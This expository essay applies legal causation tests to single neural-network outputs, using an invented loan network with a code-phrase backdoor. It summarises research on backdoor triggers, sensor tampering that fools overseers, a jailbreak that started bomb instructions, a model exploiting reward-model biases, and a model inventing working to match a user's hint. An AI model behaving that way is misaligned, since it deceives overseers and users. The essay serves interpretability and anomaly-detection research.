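# Tort law's causation tests applied to a single neural network output

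## The question and the example used throughout

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to examples rather than from rules that somebody wrote down. The same network can produce the same output from two different inputs through different internal processes, one that its makers would accept and one that they would not. In tort cases, where people sue over harm that others have done them, courts have long had to decide what caused a particular event, and they have developed tests for doing so. Those tests also apply, at least in principle, to a single output of a network.

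The usual illustration is a diamond in a vault. Cameras point at the diamond, and a model predicts, very accurately, what they will show over the next hour. The owner describes a plan for guarding the vault, and the model predicts a diamond on every screen. That prediction is correct if the diamond will still be there, but also if a thief will steal it and tamper with the cameras so that they keep showing it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the general problem. Some futures look fine on camera but are disastrous, and the model may hold information that distinguishes them from good futures but never appears in its output.

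A year later, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), in which Paul Christiano describes joint work there with Mark Xu, took the example further. Normally the diamond appears on screen because it is a stable lump of matter that reflects light into the lens. If a thief swaps in a fake between two frames of video, the picture stays the same because the thief copied the diamond's appearance. Even if the replica were perfect down to the atom, the reason would count as different, since the thief's care, not the diamond's stability, kept the image the same.

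Christiano counts three ways for the diamond to appear safe: nobody tries to steal it, somebody tries and a clever defence stops them, or somebody tampers with the sensors. The owner is content with a successful defence, but if the model's past examples contained no burglaries, a successful defence is as unfamiliar as tampering. A mechanism can therefore be anomalous, meaning absent from or very rare in the cases that define normal behaviour, and still do no harm. This is separate from whether the mechanism is sanctioned, meaning that the people responsible for the model accept it as a proper basis for the output.

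Waiting to see whether a prediction comes true is a useless check in the vault example. If the model predicts "diamond on camera" before successful tampering, its prediction is correct, because the cameras do go on to show a diamond.

Image classifiers have the same problem in a milder form. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers "airplane" either because it has detected the normal features of an airplane or because the picture contains a small checkerboard pattern that an attacker has trained it to respond to. If the checkerboard is added to a photograph of a real airplane, the correct label confirms that the answer is right but doesn't show whether the airplane's features or the checkerboard produced it. The difference matters because a model that responds to the checkerboard could also answer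 "airplane" when the pattern appears on a picture of a truck.

### What is inside a network

A network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and passes them through a series of layers. In a simple layer, each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by quantities called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the total, such as replacing anything negative with zero. Training sets the weights, which don't change afterwards in ordinary use. The intermediate numbers, which change with every input, are called activations. A component is any part of the network that a researcher can alter separately. It might be a single neuron (one of the units described above), an attention head (a unit in language models that moves information from one position in a text to another) or a learned feature (a pattern of activity spread over many neurons).

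Whoever holds the model can read every weight and every activation behind a disputed output, but it is hard to know what these numbers mean. Christiano writes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that when a model fails, nobody can tell from its activations that something has gone wrong. That is a fair description of large models in general, although detectors often catch faults that researchers have planted on purpose.

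A mechanism is a chain of computation inside the network that leads from features of the input to the output. Xu gave two examples in an interview with Daniel Filan. In the first, a model that has learned to add is given two numbers larger than any in its training. If it adds them by the same algorithm as before, Xu wants to count that as the same mechanism. In the second, a model checks the date every day and behaves well as long as it is before day 50. Its developers train it up to day 40, so the check always comes out true. On day 50 the check comes out false, and the model does something else. Xu wants to call this a different mechanism, even though the check ran every day, because part of the explanation for the good behaviour was that the check always came out true, and this no longer holds.

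Together, the examples suggest that a mechanism is coarser than a list of activations and finer than "the model ran its usual code". It is hard to say how much coarser or finer, and Xu did not claim to have a complete answer.

With this vocabulary Christiano's 2022 proposal is short to state. Let *f* be a number computed from the model's output, for instance how strongly the model predicts that the diamond will look safe. Let *D* be a set of examples on which *f* varies around its average, E[*f*]. A new input *x*\* arrives. The task is to find how much of the deviation

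*f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*]

comes from the reasons that explain the variation on *D*, and how much comes from something new. Mechanistic anomaly detection is the attempt to flag outputs where the new part matters. It differs from ordinary anomaly detection, in which a factory might pull a widget off the line because its measurements are odd. A strange input that the model handles in its usual way should pass, and an innocent-looking input that the model handles strangely should not. Keenan and colleagues call *D* the trusted set, since the whole method leans on the belief that the model works normally on those examples.

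Christiano suggested backdoors as a first test. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone trains into a model to appear only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as the checkerboard. The experimenter knows that there are two mechanisms and which inputs activate each one, so it is easy to see whether a detection method works.

The word "reasons" is the weak point. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a researcher at the Alignment Research Center concedes that nobody has yet turned the hope into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, and that the group has mostly set it aside for now while it works on explaining why models perform well in the first place. We still need an account of what it means for an output to occur because of one thing and not another, which lawyers have long argued about.

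### One event, and what courts ask about it

"Smoking causes lung cancer" is a claim about what generally happens, and it can be true even if a particular smoker's cancer came from asbestos. Similarly, a finding that some component of a network matters on average, over thousands of inputs, does not establish whether it mattered on the input somebody is complaining about.

According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, when lawyers call something necessary or sufficient, they mean necessary or sufficient in the circumstances at issue, such as what it took to kill this person on this occasion rather than what it takes to kill people in general. How a claimant describes the cause also matters. If Smith drives a Mercedes at sixty miles an hour through a built-up area and injures someone, the claimant has to connect the injury to the speed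 rather than to the Mercedes, though both descriptions of the drive are true. The same point applies to neural networks. "The input caused the output" is nearly always true but uninformative, so it is more useful to ask which feature of the input caused the output, and through which part of the network.

Courts then divide causation into two parts. In *Doull v. Foster* (2021), a medical malpractice case, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court explained that a defendant must be both a factual cause and a legal cause of the harm. Conduct is a factual cause if it brought about the harm. Legal cause concerns how far responsibility should reach, and it requires the harm to fall within the foreseeable risk that the negligent conduct created. The court described legal cause as a matter of policy and pragmatic judgment. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of the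 law, calls it "scope of liability", which is a better name because it does not sound like a second kind of causation.

An English case shows that a doctor's failure can be a factual cause of a loss without making her liable for it. In the UK Supreme Court's *Khan (Respondent) v Meadows (Appellant)* (2021), a family doctor had a duty to advise Ms Meadows on whether she carried the haemophilia gene. Her son was born with both haemophilia and autism. Benyounes (2021) explains in *Scope of Duty of Care* that the boy would not have been born but for the doctor's failure to warn of the risk, so under the but-for test the failure was a factual cause of the costs of both conditions. But the court held the doctor liable only for the haemophilia costs, because autism lay outside what she had undertaken to advise on. Gatehouse Chambers' *What is the scope of duty in clinical and other professional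 negligence* puts the agreed damages at £1.6 million for haemophilia and £9 million for both conditions, so the limit on scope reduced the damages by £7.4 million.

For a network, the factual question is whether a hidden trigger produced this output. That is separate from whether the output should stand, who should be held responsible for it and whether anybody objects to it. These questions are easy to confuse because people tend to look for causes only once they are unhappy. Whether a mechanism is objectionable has no bearing on whether it caused the output. A mechanism can also be worth removing even if it has caused nothing. The law punishes unlawful possession of a firearm that has hurt nobody, and a developer has a similar reason to remove a backdoor that nobody has used yet.

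Courts may be able to help with the factual question, partly because judges have practice at answering it. They have to decide cases in which two causes were present at once, and they cannot leave a case undecided because it raises a hard philosophical problem. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* cites J. L. Austin's view that philosophers may have as much to learn from lawyers about causation as lawyers have from philosophers. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, whose book on the subject Lipton (1992) discusses in *Causation Outside the Law*, argued that the causal principles courts use rest on distinctions people already draw in ordinary causal judgments. If they are right, the tests are not specific to injuries and lawsuits, which gives some reason to think they will work elsewhere.

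One weakness in the argument is that legal concepts get part of their meaning from the purposes they serve, as the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry stresses, and the purpose of legal causation is to assign responsibility. The court in *Doull* acknowledged this when it explained that courts depart from the usual test in some situations to avoid "unjust and illogical results". Illogical results matter to anyone who wants to know what happened inside a network, but injustice to a claimant doesn't, so a rule that rests on fairness alone has no obvious use there. Each test therefore needs to be checked for whether it rests on logic or fairness.

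### The worked network

Real networks have too many parts for a first look at these tests, so a very small invented one will serve. It handles loan applications and looks at two things. The input *s* is 1 if the applicant's repayment record is good and 0 if not. The input *t* is 1 if a certain code phrase appears somewhere in the application and 0 if not. Route S writes 1 when *s* = 1, and route T writes 1 when *t* = 1; otherwise each writes 0. The network then computes

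score = 3S + 3T − 2

and approves the loan if the score is above zero. The bank sanctions route S. It does not sanction route T, which is a backdoor of the simplest possible sort.

| | Good record (*s*) | Code phrase (*t*) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | −2 | refuse |
| Case 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | approve |
| Case 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | approve |
| Case 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | approve |

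Cases 1 and 2 have the same score and the same decision, so nobody could tell them apart from the output. They also show how a general tendency can differ from a single event. If one application in ten thousand contains the phrase, "This network approves people for their repayment records" is a good description of the network but false of Case 2. An auditor who tests that description on a few hundred ordinary applications will probably find no exception.

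Christiano's formula gives clear answers up to a point. In a trusted set where half the applicants have good records and none use the phrase, half the scores are 1 and half are −2, so the average is −0.5. Case 1 is 1.5 above the average, all of it from S. Case 2 is also 1.5 above, but S contributes −1.5, because the record is worse than average, and T contributes +3. Case 3 is 4.5 above, with 1.5 from S and 3 from T.

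The score can be divided neatly because it is a sum, but the approval is a yes or a no, and in Case 3 each route was strong enough to produce the yes on its own. We can therefore know that two-thirds of the deviation came through T without knowing whether the code phrase caused the approval. Checking the answer doesn't help either, because the applicant has a good record and the approval is correct by the bank's own standard.

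Something like Case 3 can also occur in language models. The Alignment Research Center proposed a test problem in which a model answers "yes" when asked whether at least one of two propositions is true. The challenge is to tell whether it does so because it treats the first as true or because it treats the second as true. Case 3 corresponds to a model that treats both as true.

Variants of the loan network keep the same two inputs and the same meaning for S and T. They change only how the routes interact, for example by letting one route switch the other off.

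## The but-for test and removing part of a network

Under section 26 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, conduct is a factual cause of harm if "the harm would not have occurred absent the conduct". This is the law's usual test for factual cause, and lawyers call it the but-for test because the harm would not have happened but for the conduct. The conduct must have been a necessary condition of the harm, though it need not have been the only one. For example, a driver's speed and a pedestrian's decision to cross without looking can both be but-for causes of one injury, since removing either would have prevented it.

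*Doull v. Foster* illustrates the but-for test. In the spring of 2011, Laura Doull saw a nurse practitioner, Anna Foster, three times about shortness of breath. Foster attributed it to asthma and allergies, but Doull had blood clots in her lungs. She died in 2015 of complications from a disease the clots caused. A lung specialist testified that the clots were already chronic by the spring of 2011 and that diagnosing them then would not have changed the outcome. The jury found that Foster was negligent in missing the clots but that her negligence did not cause the death.

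Doull's family appealed. They argued that when several things may have caused a harm, the jury should consider only whether the negligence was a "substantial contributing factor". The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court disagreed. It held that an event can have any number of but-for causes, so the test still works when there are several possible causes. The court also dropped the substantial-factor wording from most negligence cases because it made it easy for jurors to skip the question of causation, but kept it for cases involving asbestos and other toxic exposures. It noted that over two-thirds of American jurisdictions seem to require but-for causation in most cases.

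English courts also start with the but-for test. In the UK Supreme Court's *Davies (Respondent) v Bridgend County Borough Council (Appellant)* (2024), Lord Burrows called it the "standard approach in tort" and illustrated it with the case of a night-watchman who went to hospital vomiting. The doctor negligently sent him home without an examination, and he died of arsenic poisoning five hours later. His widow lost her claim because he would have died even with proper treatment. Courts in both countries make exceptions, chiefly for cases where two causes were each enough on their own to produce the harm.

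### Ablation and activation patching

A researcher can apply the but-for test to a network through ablation, which means disabling one component and running the model again. The researcher first runs the model normally on an input and records the output. They then run it on the same input but overwrite the component's activity with a neutral value, such as zero, before the remaining layers compute the new output.

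Activation patching differs only in where the replacement comes from. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates it with grammar. After "The manager" a language model should prefer "is" to "are", and after "The managers" it should prefer "are". To learn whether a component carries the information that the subject is singular, a researcher does the following:

1. Run the model on "The managers" and save the component's activity, *a*′.
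2. Run the model on "The manager" and measure *y*, the score for "are" minus the score for "is".
3. Run the model on "The manager" again with *a*′ in place of the component's own activity, and measure *y* once more.

The change in *y* is the indirect effect of the component, so called because it captures the influence of the input that passes through that component on its way to the output. For an input *x* and a component *a*,

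IE = *y*(*x*; *a* ← *a*′) − *y*(*x*)

where the arrow means that the researcher has overwritten *a* with *a*′. The formula covers ablation too, with zero or some other neutral value as *a*′.

Researchers usually average the effect of removing a component over many inputs. To explain one output, they need the effect for that input alone, and they also need to know whether removing the component changes the decision. Removing a component can change a score substantially, but if the score stays on the same side of the decision threshold, the component is not a but-for cause of the decision.

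In Case 1 of the loan network, the applicant has a good record and the application does not contain the code phrase. Setting route S to zero lowers the score from 1 to −2, an indirect effect of −3, and turns the approval into a refusal. Setting route T to zero changes nothing, since it was already zero. The good record was therefore a but-for cause of the approval, and the backdoor was not. In Case 2, removing T turns the approval into a refusal and removing S has no effect, so two reruns of each case are enough to tell the two cases apart. In Case 3, either route is sufficient for approval, so removing either one alone does not change the decision and neither passes the test.

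Patching can run in two directions, which *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, labels by purpose. Putting the contrasting run's value into the disputed run shows whether the component was necessary, and putting the disputed run's value into the contrasting run shows whether it is sufficient. Only the first corresponds to the but-for test. In the loan network, the second would mean copying T from Case 2 into an application with a bad record and no phrase, which the network would then approve. That proves the backdoor can produce an approval, but not that it was needed for any approval the bank has actually issued. An auditor also cannot infer one result from the other. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, even in an idealised model, the strength of one effect does not limit the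 strength of the other without further assumptions.

### Rerunning a single output

The *Doull* jury had to choose between two experts' opinions about what would have happened in the spring of 2011 if Foster had made the right diagnosis. Nobody could run that spring again to see which expert was right. An investigator who has a network's weights and input can rerun the network with one component changed and everything else left as it was, which is the greatest advantage an investigator of networks has over a court.

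The but-for test is harder to apply to language models because their output is partly random. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a sampler picks one using random numbers. Those numbers come from a seed, a starting value that determines the whole sequence. An investigator who knows the seed can reuse it, so that the second run differs from the first only in the altered component. A sensible first step is to rerun the model with nothing altered, because on some hardware the rounding of numbers depends on how the machine groups its work, and a tiny difference can change which token is picked when the choice is close. If the unaltered rerun does not reproduce the original output, a different output from the altered model is weak evidence that the alteration caused the difference.

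A fixed seed can also make a trivial influence look decisive. Suppose a model gives "approve" a probability of 0.60, and the sampler picks "approve" whenever its random number falls below that. With this seed, the number is 0.59. If removing a component lowers the probability to 0.58, the answer flips, and the component passes the but-for test even though it shifted the probability by only two percentage points. With almost any other random number, removing it would have made no difference to the answer. An investigator should therefore report the change in probability alongside the test result.

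The test is harder still to apply to long outputs. A language model chooses each word based on the words it has already written, so once the rerun departs from the original, the model is responding to a different text. Comparing the fortieth word of each answer then means very little. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, gives an example of how much one word can matter. It describes a trick prompt that got the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model to start giving instructions for a bomb. After writing "mix", the model broke off in about 30% of completions. Once it had written "potassium" as the next word, it was very likely to go on listing ingredients to the end of the clause or sentence.

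One remedy is to hold the original text fixed. The investigator feeds the model its own earlier words and checks how the removal changes the probability of each next word in the original. This keeps the two runs aligned, but it hides any influence that works by changing an earlier word. The other remedy is to let the rerun produce different text and describe the output more coarsely. Courts routinely describe outcomes this way. In *Davies*, Lord Burrows recalled an 1898 case in which a druggist had negligently supplied poison to a woman who was already dying. The court awarded nothing for the death because she would have died at much the same time anyway, and it did not matter that she would have died in a slightly different way.

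Lindsey and colleagues used the coarse method on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to please a flawed scoring system. One supposed flaw was that the system rewarded answers that mention the emergency number whenever the law comes up. After listing some top law schools, the model added a reminder to call 9-1-1 on seeing a crime. Lindsey and colleagues restarted it 50 times from the end of the list. It mentioned 9-1-1 in 42% of the continuations and urged the user to vote, another rewarded habit, in 56%. When they suppressed the features that represented the scoring system's biases, the figures fell to 6% and 0%. These lower rates are strong evidence that those features drove the behaviour on this prompt. They do not establish that a particular reminder would have been missing without the features, since 3 of the 50 altered runs still contained one.

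### What to put in place of the missing part

To imagine a world without some conduct, a court has to imagine something in its place. In *Doull*, the judge told the jurors to consider whether the harm would have occurred but for the defendant's *negligence*, so they replaced the carelessness with careful conduct. They pictured the same nurse making the right diagnosis, rather than a clinic with no nurse.

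The choice of what to remove can decide the case. In *Davies*, Japanese knotweed had spread from a council's land onto a neighbour's land well before 2004, but the council was at fault only from 2013 to 2018, for failing to treat it. Land that has had knotweed loses value even after treatment, and the neighbour claimed £4,900 for that loss. The loss disappears if we remove the plant, but it remains if we remove only the council's five years of fault, because the plant had already done the damage. The UK Supreme Court removed only the fault and awarded nothing.

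Some courts go further and require the harm to depend on the aspect of the conduct that made it wrongful. Suppose an unlicensed but careful driver hits someone who runs into the road. The injury would not have happened without the drive, but a licence would not have prevented it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts apply this rule "occasionally and inconsistently".

A Pennsylvania case, *Berry v. Sugar Notch Borough* (1899), shows why. A streetcar driver was speeding in a storm when a tree fell on his car. He sued the borough over the tree, and the borough replied that his speeding had put him underneath it. The court found for the driver, reasoning that his arrival at that moment was pure chance. But replacing the speeding with lawful driving does not settle whether the tree would have hit the streetcar. If the driver had left at the same time and kept to the limit,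 he would have been further back when the tree fell, but he could also have kept to the limit, left a little earlier and been right under it. Requiring careful conduct narrows down the alternatives but sometimes leaves more than one.

A network lacks even an accepted standard for how a neuron or an attention head should behave when it is not contributing to an answer, so the researcher has to choose a replacement for its output, and different choices can give different verdicts. Three replacements are common. Zero ablation sets the output to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over some collection of inputs. Patching uses its value on one other input, which may be carefully matched or, in resample ablation, drawn at random.

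The loan network is simple enough to show the disagreement in full. We return to Case 1, in which the network approves an applicant with a good record, and replace the output of route S.

| Replacement for S in Case 1 | Value | Score | Decision | Was the record a but-for cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −2 | refuse | yes |
| Same application with a bad record | 0 | −2 | refuse | yes |
| Mean, if half of applicants have good records | 0.5 | −0.5 | refuse | yes |
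| Mean, if 80% of applicants have good records | 0.8 | 0.4 | approve | no |

The applicant and the network are the same in the last two rows, and only the other applicants differ. With mean ablation, the investigator tests whether an average record would have been good enough, and in a population of reliable borrowers it would.

Zero looks safer here only because route S happens to write 0 for a bad record. Suppose the engineers had built it to write 5 for a bad record and 6 for a good one, and had changed the formula to 3S + 3T − 17 to compensate. Every application would get the same score as before. In Case 2, the record is bad and the code phrase produced the approval. Setting S to zero would now drop the score from 1 to −14 and turn the approval into a refusal. The investigator would wrongly conclude that the approval depended on the applicant having a good record. *How Much Do Circuits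 Tell Us?* (2026) makes the general point that zero is an arbitrary value for a component and there is no reason to expect it to be neutral.

The problem may be milder for a hidden trigger. In the original loan network, route T is inactive on every application in the trusted set, so its average there is zero. Its value on the same application without the phrase is also zero. All three replacements therefore give the same result, that the phrase caused the approval in Case 2. This depends on the backdoor having a component to itself, which no one can count on in a large model.

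### How much the replacement matters in practice

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain why the choice of replacement matters so much. Overwriting a component deletes the information it carried about the input, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure. It can also insert false information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. The replacement may cause later layers to respond as if the input were different, or it may conflict with information from other components and produce activity that never arose in training.

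Their solution is to look for the constant that does the least damage. If *M*(*X*) is the model's normal output on an input *X*, and *M*(*X*, *a*) is its output with the component fixed at *a*, the replacement is

*a*\* = the value of *a* that minimises E[*L*(*M*(*X*, *a*), *M*(*X*))]

where *L* measures how far apart the two outputs are and E is the average over the inputs for a given task. Any replacement chosen without regard to the input removes all the component's information about it. If one such replacement does more damage than another, the extra damage can't come from the missing information, so it must come from spoofing.

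Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2-small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the answer is "John". For the median component, the effect under the optimal constant was 11.1% of the effect under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. By their reasoning, almost nine-tenths of the effect measured under zero ablation was a side effect of using zero as the replacement value.

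The methods also disagreed about which components mattered most. Li and Janson correlated each method's ranking with the one they got by patching in activity from the same sentence with different names. The correlation was 0.590 for zero ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation, 0.828 for resampling and 0.907 for the optimal constant, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

Optimal ablation is a better measure of a component's average importance, but it does not solve the problem for a single output, because its constant is set to minimise disruption across the whole population. If 80% of loan applicants have good records and none use the phrase, the constant that preserves the most decisions is one high enough to approve everybody. With S fixed at that value, Case 1 stays approved, so the good record does not count as a cause, just as it did not under the mean.

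Other results show that the choice of replacement value matters a good deal in some experiments and hardly at all in others. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ablated GPT-2-small's attention heads one at a time to try to identify its backup components, which take over when others fail. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with resampled values, 0.699 with random noise matched to the heads' usual activity, and 0.753 with means. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), replacing weights with zero gave nearly the same results as replacing them with their overall average, because that average was tiny compared with the weights removed. This result for weights gives little reason to expect the same for activations whose average is far from zero.

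A replacement value taken from a real input can still put the network in a state that does not occur naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove this with a circle. Suppose the natural states of a two-neuron layer fill a circle of radius *r*. One input puts the layer at (*r*, 0) and another puts it at (0, *r*). Patching the first neuron's value from the first input into the second gives (*r*, *r*), which is about 1.41*r* from the centre and so outside the circle, even though each value occurs naturally. They found that three popular methods of intervention similarly pushed real networks away from their natural range.

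The unnatural state often does no harm, because the difference doesn't affect later layers. It causes problems when it activates a pathway that is dormant in ordinary use. The output may then change just as the researcher predicted, but through a pathway that played no part in producing the original output. A court would have the same problem with a reconstruction of a car crash in which the investigators had accidentally cut the brake line.

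No single replacement has become standard, but recent work suggests some good practices. The simplest is to repeat the experiment with a different replacement and see if the result holds. *Conditional Co-Ablation* does this with four replacements, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* does it with zeros and means. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of finding the parts of a network that perform a task, finds the optimal constant by starting from the mean and adjusting it step by step until the model's errors stop falling. The *reward-lens* documentation recommends zero ablation when no contrasting input is available, and the library includes a tool for checking whether a patched state has strayed from the normal range. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) adds a control that every single-output investigation could use, in which the researcher makes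 an arbitrary change of the same size at the same place. If that also flips the output, the original result is little evidence of what the component was doing.

Another habit worth borrowing from the law is naming the alternative as part of the finding. "The loan went through because the record was good rather than bad" is true of Case 1 under any of these methods, since it specifies the replacement. "The loan went through because of the record" leaves the replacement open, so its truth can depend on unrelated people, as the table above shows. For a suspected trigger, the obvious alternative is the same input with the trigger deleted. This is the closest a network comes to the careful conduct that the law uses as its alternative, although the investigator has to know or guess what the trigger is.

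### A model that worked backwards from a hint

One investigation by Lindsey and colleagues resembles a court's inquiry into a single event. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model released in October 2024, to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. The user mentioned having worked it out by hand and got 4. The model can't compute such a cosine directly, but it wrote out its working, gave the cosine as 0.8 and multiplied by 5 to get 4.

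The researchers suspected that the model had started from the user's answer and divided by 5 to get the intermediate figure. Reading the written steps could not settle this. Checking the figure could not either, because the true cosine, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755, which rounds to 0.8, the same figure the division gives.

Their suspicion came from a map of the computation behind this one answer. They had trained a more readable stand-in for parts of the model, made up of 30 million features, and traced which of these contributed to the "8" in "0.8". The map contained features for the "4" in the user's hint, for the "5", for dividing by 5 and for the step from 4 ÷ 5 to 0.8. Because the map described the stand-in, the researchers treated it as a hypothesis and tested it on the original model by suppressing each group of features in turn. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or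 division moved the answer away from 0.8, and suppressing those for the result of the division made an answer beginning with 8 less likely.

These are but-for tests on components, and the baseline problem affects them. The researchers suppressed a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its original value rather than to zero. The results therefore show that the answer was sensitive to those features, but not exactly what the model would have written if the features had merely been inactive.

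A second experiment avoids the difficulty because it changes only the input. The researchers varied the number in the user's hint, and each time the model produced working that led to the new number. When they did the same with a problem the model could solve, which involved the square root of 0.64, it always reached the correct answer, though with some second-guessing. The replacement hints are all natural because a user could have typed any of them. The hint was a but-for cause of the answer in the first problem but not in the second, and the suppression experiments show which parts of the network it worked through.

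The finding is persuasive for this prompt, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers chose the example and had a good idea of what they would find. They estimate that their maps gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also could not explain why the model attended to the hint, because their method does not trace how the network computes which parts of the text its attention heads draw on.

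Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) have since looked for the same behaviour across several families of models, using multiple-choice questions with a planted hint. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to recognise answers driven by the hint. The probes worked even when the written reasoning showed little sign of the hint's influence, and some worked before the model had written anything. A probe detects a pattern that tends to accompany hint-driven answers, so it can flag suspicious answers with little computation. Establishing that the hint caused a particular answer still requires rerunning the model without the hint.

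## The NESS test and formal definitions of actual cause

In Case 3 of the loan network, the good record and the code phrase were each enough for an approval, so neither passes the but-for test. An auditor who relied on that test alone would have to conclude that neither caused the approval. Courts have faced the same absurd result when separate fires merge and burn down a house. The best-known solution is to count a condition as a cause if it was a necessary part of some group of conditions that was enough for the result, even if the result would have happened without it.

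### From Hart and Honoré to Wright

Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, trace the idea behind the NESS test to John Stuart Mill. Mill pointed out in 1843 that an effect follows from a set of conditions, and that people pick out one of them as "the cause" to suit their purposes. A match lights because somebody strikes it, but also because it is dry and there is oxygen in the room. Hart and Honoré brought this idea into the law in 1959. They counted a condition as causally relevant if it was needed to complete a set of conditions that was enough for the result. Two such sets can exist at once, so the approach can handle cases where two fires merge.

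In 1965 the philosopher John Mackie called a similar idea an INUS condition, short for an "insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition". Suppose a short circuit starts a house fire. The short circuit is insufficient because it needs something flammable nearby, but non-redundant because the flammable material would not have caught fire by itself. Together they are sufficient for a fire but unnecessary, because houses also burn for other reasons. Mackie used this idea to describe general causal laws, but according to Wright and Puppe he still insisted on the but-for test for single events, so his version does not help with Case 3.

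Wright (1985), in *Causation in Tort Law*, returned to Hart and Honoré's version and named it the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". The German legal scholar Ingeborg Puppe had begun to defend much the same test in 1980, and for years neither knew of the other's work. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, reported that most scholars thought Wright's analysis an improvement on Hart and Honoré's. They also persuaded Wright to tighten his wording. In the version that Wright (2001), in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, settled on, a condition *c* was a cause of a result *e* if and only if there is a set of conditions, including *c*, such that:

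1. every condition in the set actually existed on that occasion;
2. the set was sufficient for *e*;
3. the set would not have been sufficient without *c*.

The third requirement keeps out irrelevant facts. Wright imagines that the person who carelessly started a fire had a pink ribbon in her hair. A sufficient set stays sufficient when the ribbon is added, but it would also be sufficient without the ribbon.

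The first requirement excludes causes that might have operated but did not. In Case 1, the code phrase would have produced an approval if it had been in the application, but it was not there, so it cannot belong to any set that explains the approval. Wright also applies the requirement to the intermediate steps, which matters when one process cuts another off before it finishes.

| | Actual conditions | Decision | Smallest sufficient sets | NESS causes |
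|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | *s* = 0, *t* = 0 | refuse | {*s* = 0, *t* = 0} | bad record, absence of the phrase |
| Case 1 | *s* = 1, *t* = 0 | approve | {*s* = 1} | good record |
| Case 2 | *s* = 0, *t* = 1 | approve | {*t* = 1} | code phrase |
| Case 3 | *s* = 1, *t* = 1 | approve | {*s* = 1} and {*t* = 1} | good record, code phrase |

In the first three rows, the NESS test gives the same results as the but-for test. In Case 3, the code phrase is a cause of the approval under the NESS test, even though the applicant would have been approved without it.

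The test also covers causes that were neither necessary nor sufficient on their own. In *Warren v. Parkhurst* (1904), twenty-six mill owners discharged sewage into a creek above the claimant's land. Each discharge was too small to cause harm, but the combined stench made the land useless. If fifteen discharges were enough to do that, any one discharge completes a sufficient set with fourteen of the others, so all twenty-six were causes. Large networks are probably more often like the creek than like Case 3, since a typical output depends on many small contributions.

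Wright and Puppe disagree about how far to take this. Suppose the code phrase were worth 1 point instead of 3, so that the score was 3S + T − 2. With a good record and the phrase, the score is 2. The record is necessary and sufficient for the approval, and the phrase is neither. Wright would still count the phrase as a cause by describing the record less precisely, as contributing *more than 1 point*. That description is true, but it guarantees approval only with the phrase's extra point. Puppe refuses to describe an actual condition as smaller than it was so that another can count as a cause, so on her view the phrase was not a cause.

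This dispute could matter a great deal for networks, because thousands of components may each push the score slightly towards the model's output, and on Wright's view every one of them is a cause. Courts can accept such a long list because a separate rule usually excuses trivial contributors from liability. An auditor who follows Wright would need a similar rule.

Wright concedes that jurors can't be expected to apply the test in full. West, in *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, recommends it to Scottish courts but notes that American courts did not appear to use it, despite its prominence among American scholars. In practice, Wright suggests starting with the but-for test and continuing only if the condition fails it. The next question is whether the condition was sufficient independently of its competitors, and the last is whether it contributed, however slightly,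 to a causal process that actually ran to completion. The first two steps translate easily into experiments on a network. The experimenter removes the component and, if the output persists, removes its competitors instead.

### The Halpern–Pearl definition

The NESS test is a verbal formula, and people can disagree about what "sufficient" means in it. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl define causes mathematically, on a causal model. The model consists of variables and an equation for each variable that gives its value in terms of the others or of background conditions. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value, after which everything downstream is worked out afresh. Ablation and activation patching are both interventions in this sense. The loan network has the equations

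S = *s*, T = *t*, and A = 1 if 3S + 3T − 2 > 0, otherwise A = 0

where A = 1 means approval.

Halpern and Pearl's definition has gone through several versions. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, use the modified version that Halpern published in 2015. Under it, a set of variables *X* with the values *x* is an actual cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions:

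- **AC1.** *X* really had the values *x*, and φ really occurred.
- **AC2.** There are other values *x*′ for *X*, and a set *W* of other variables with actual values *w*, such that φ fails when *X* is set to *x*′ and *W* is held at *w*. In symbols, [*X* ← *x*′, *W* ← *w*] ¬φ.
- **AC3.** No smaller part of *X* meets AC1 and AC2.

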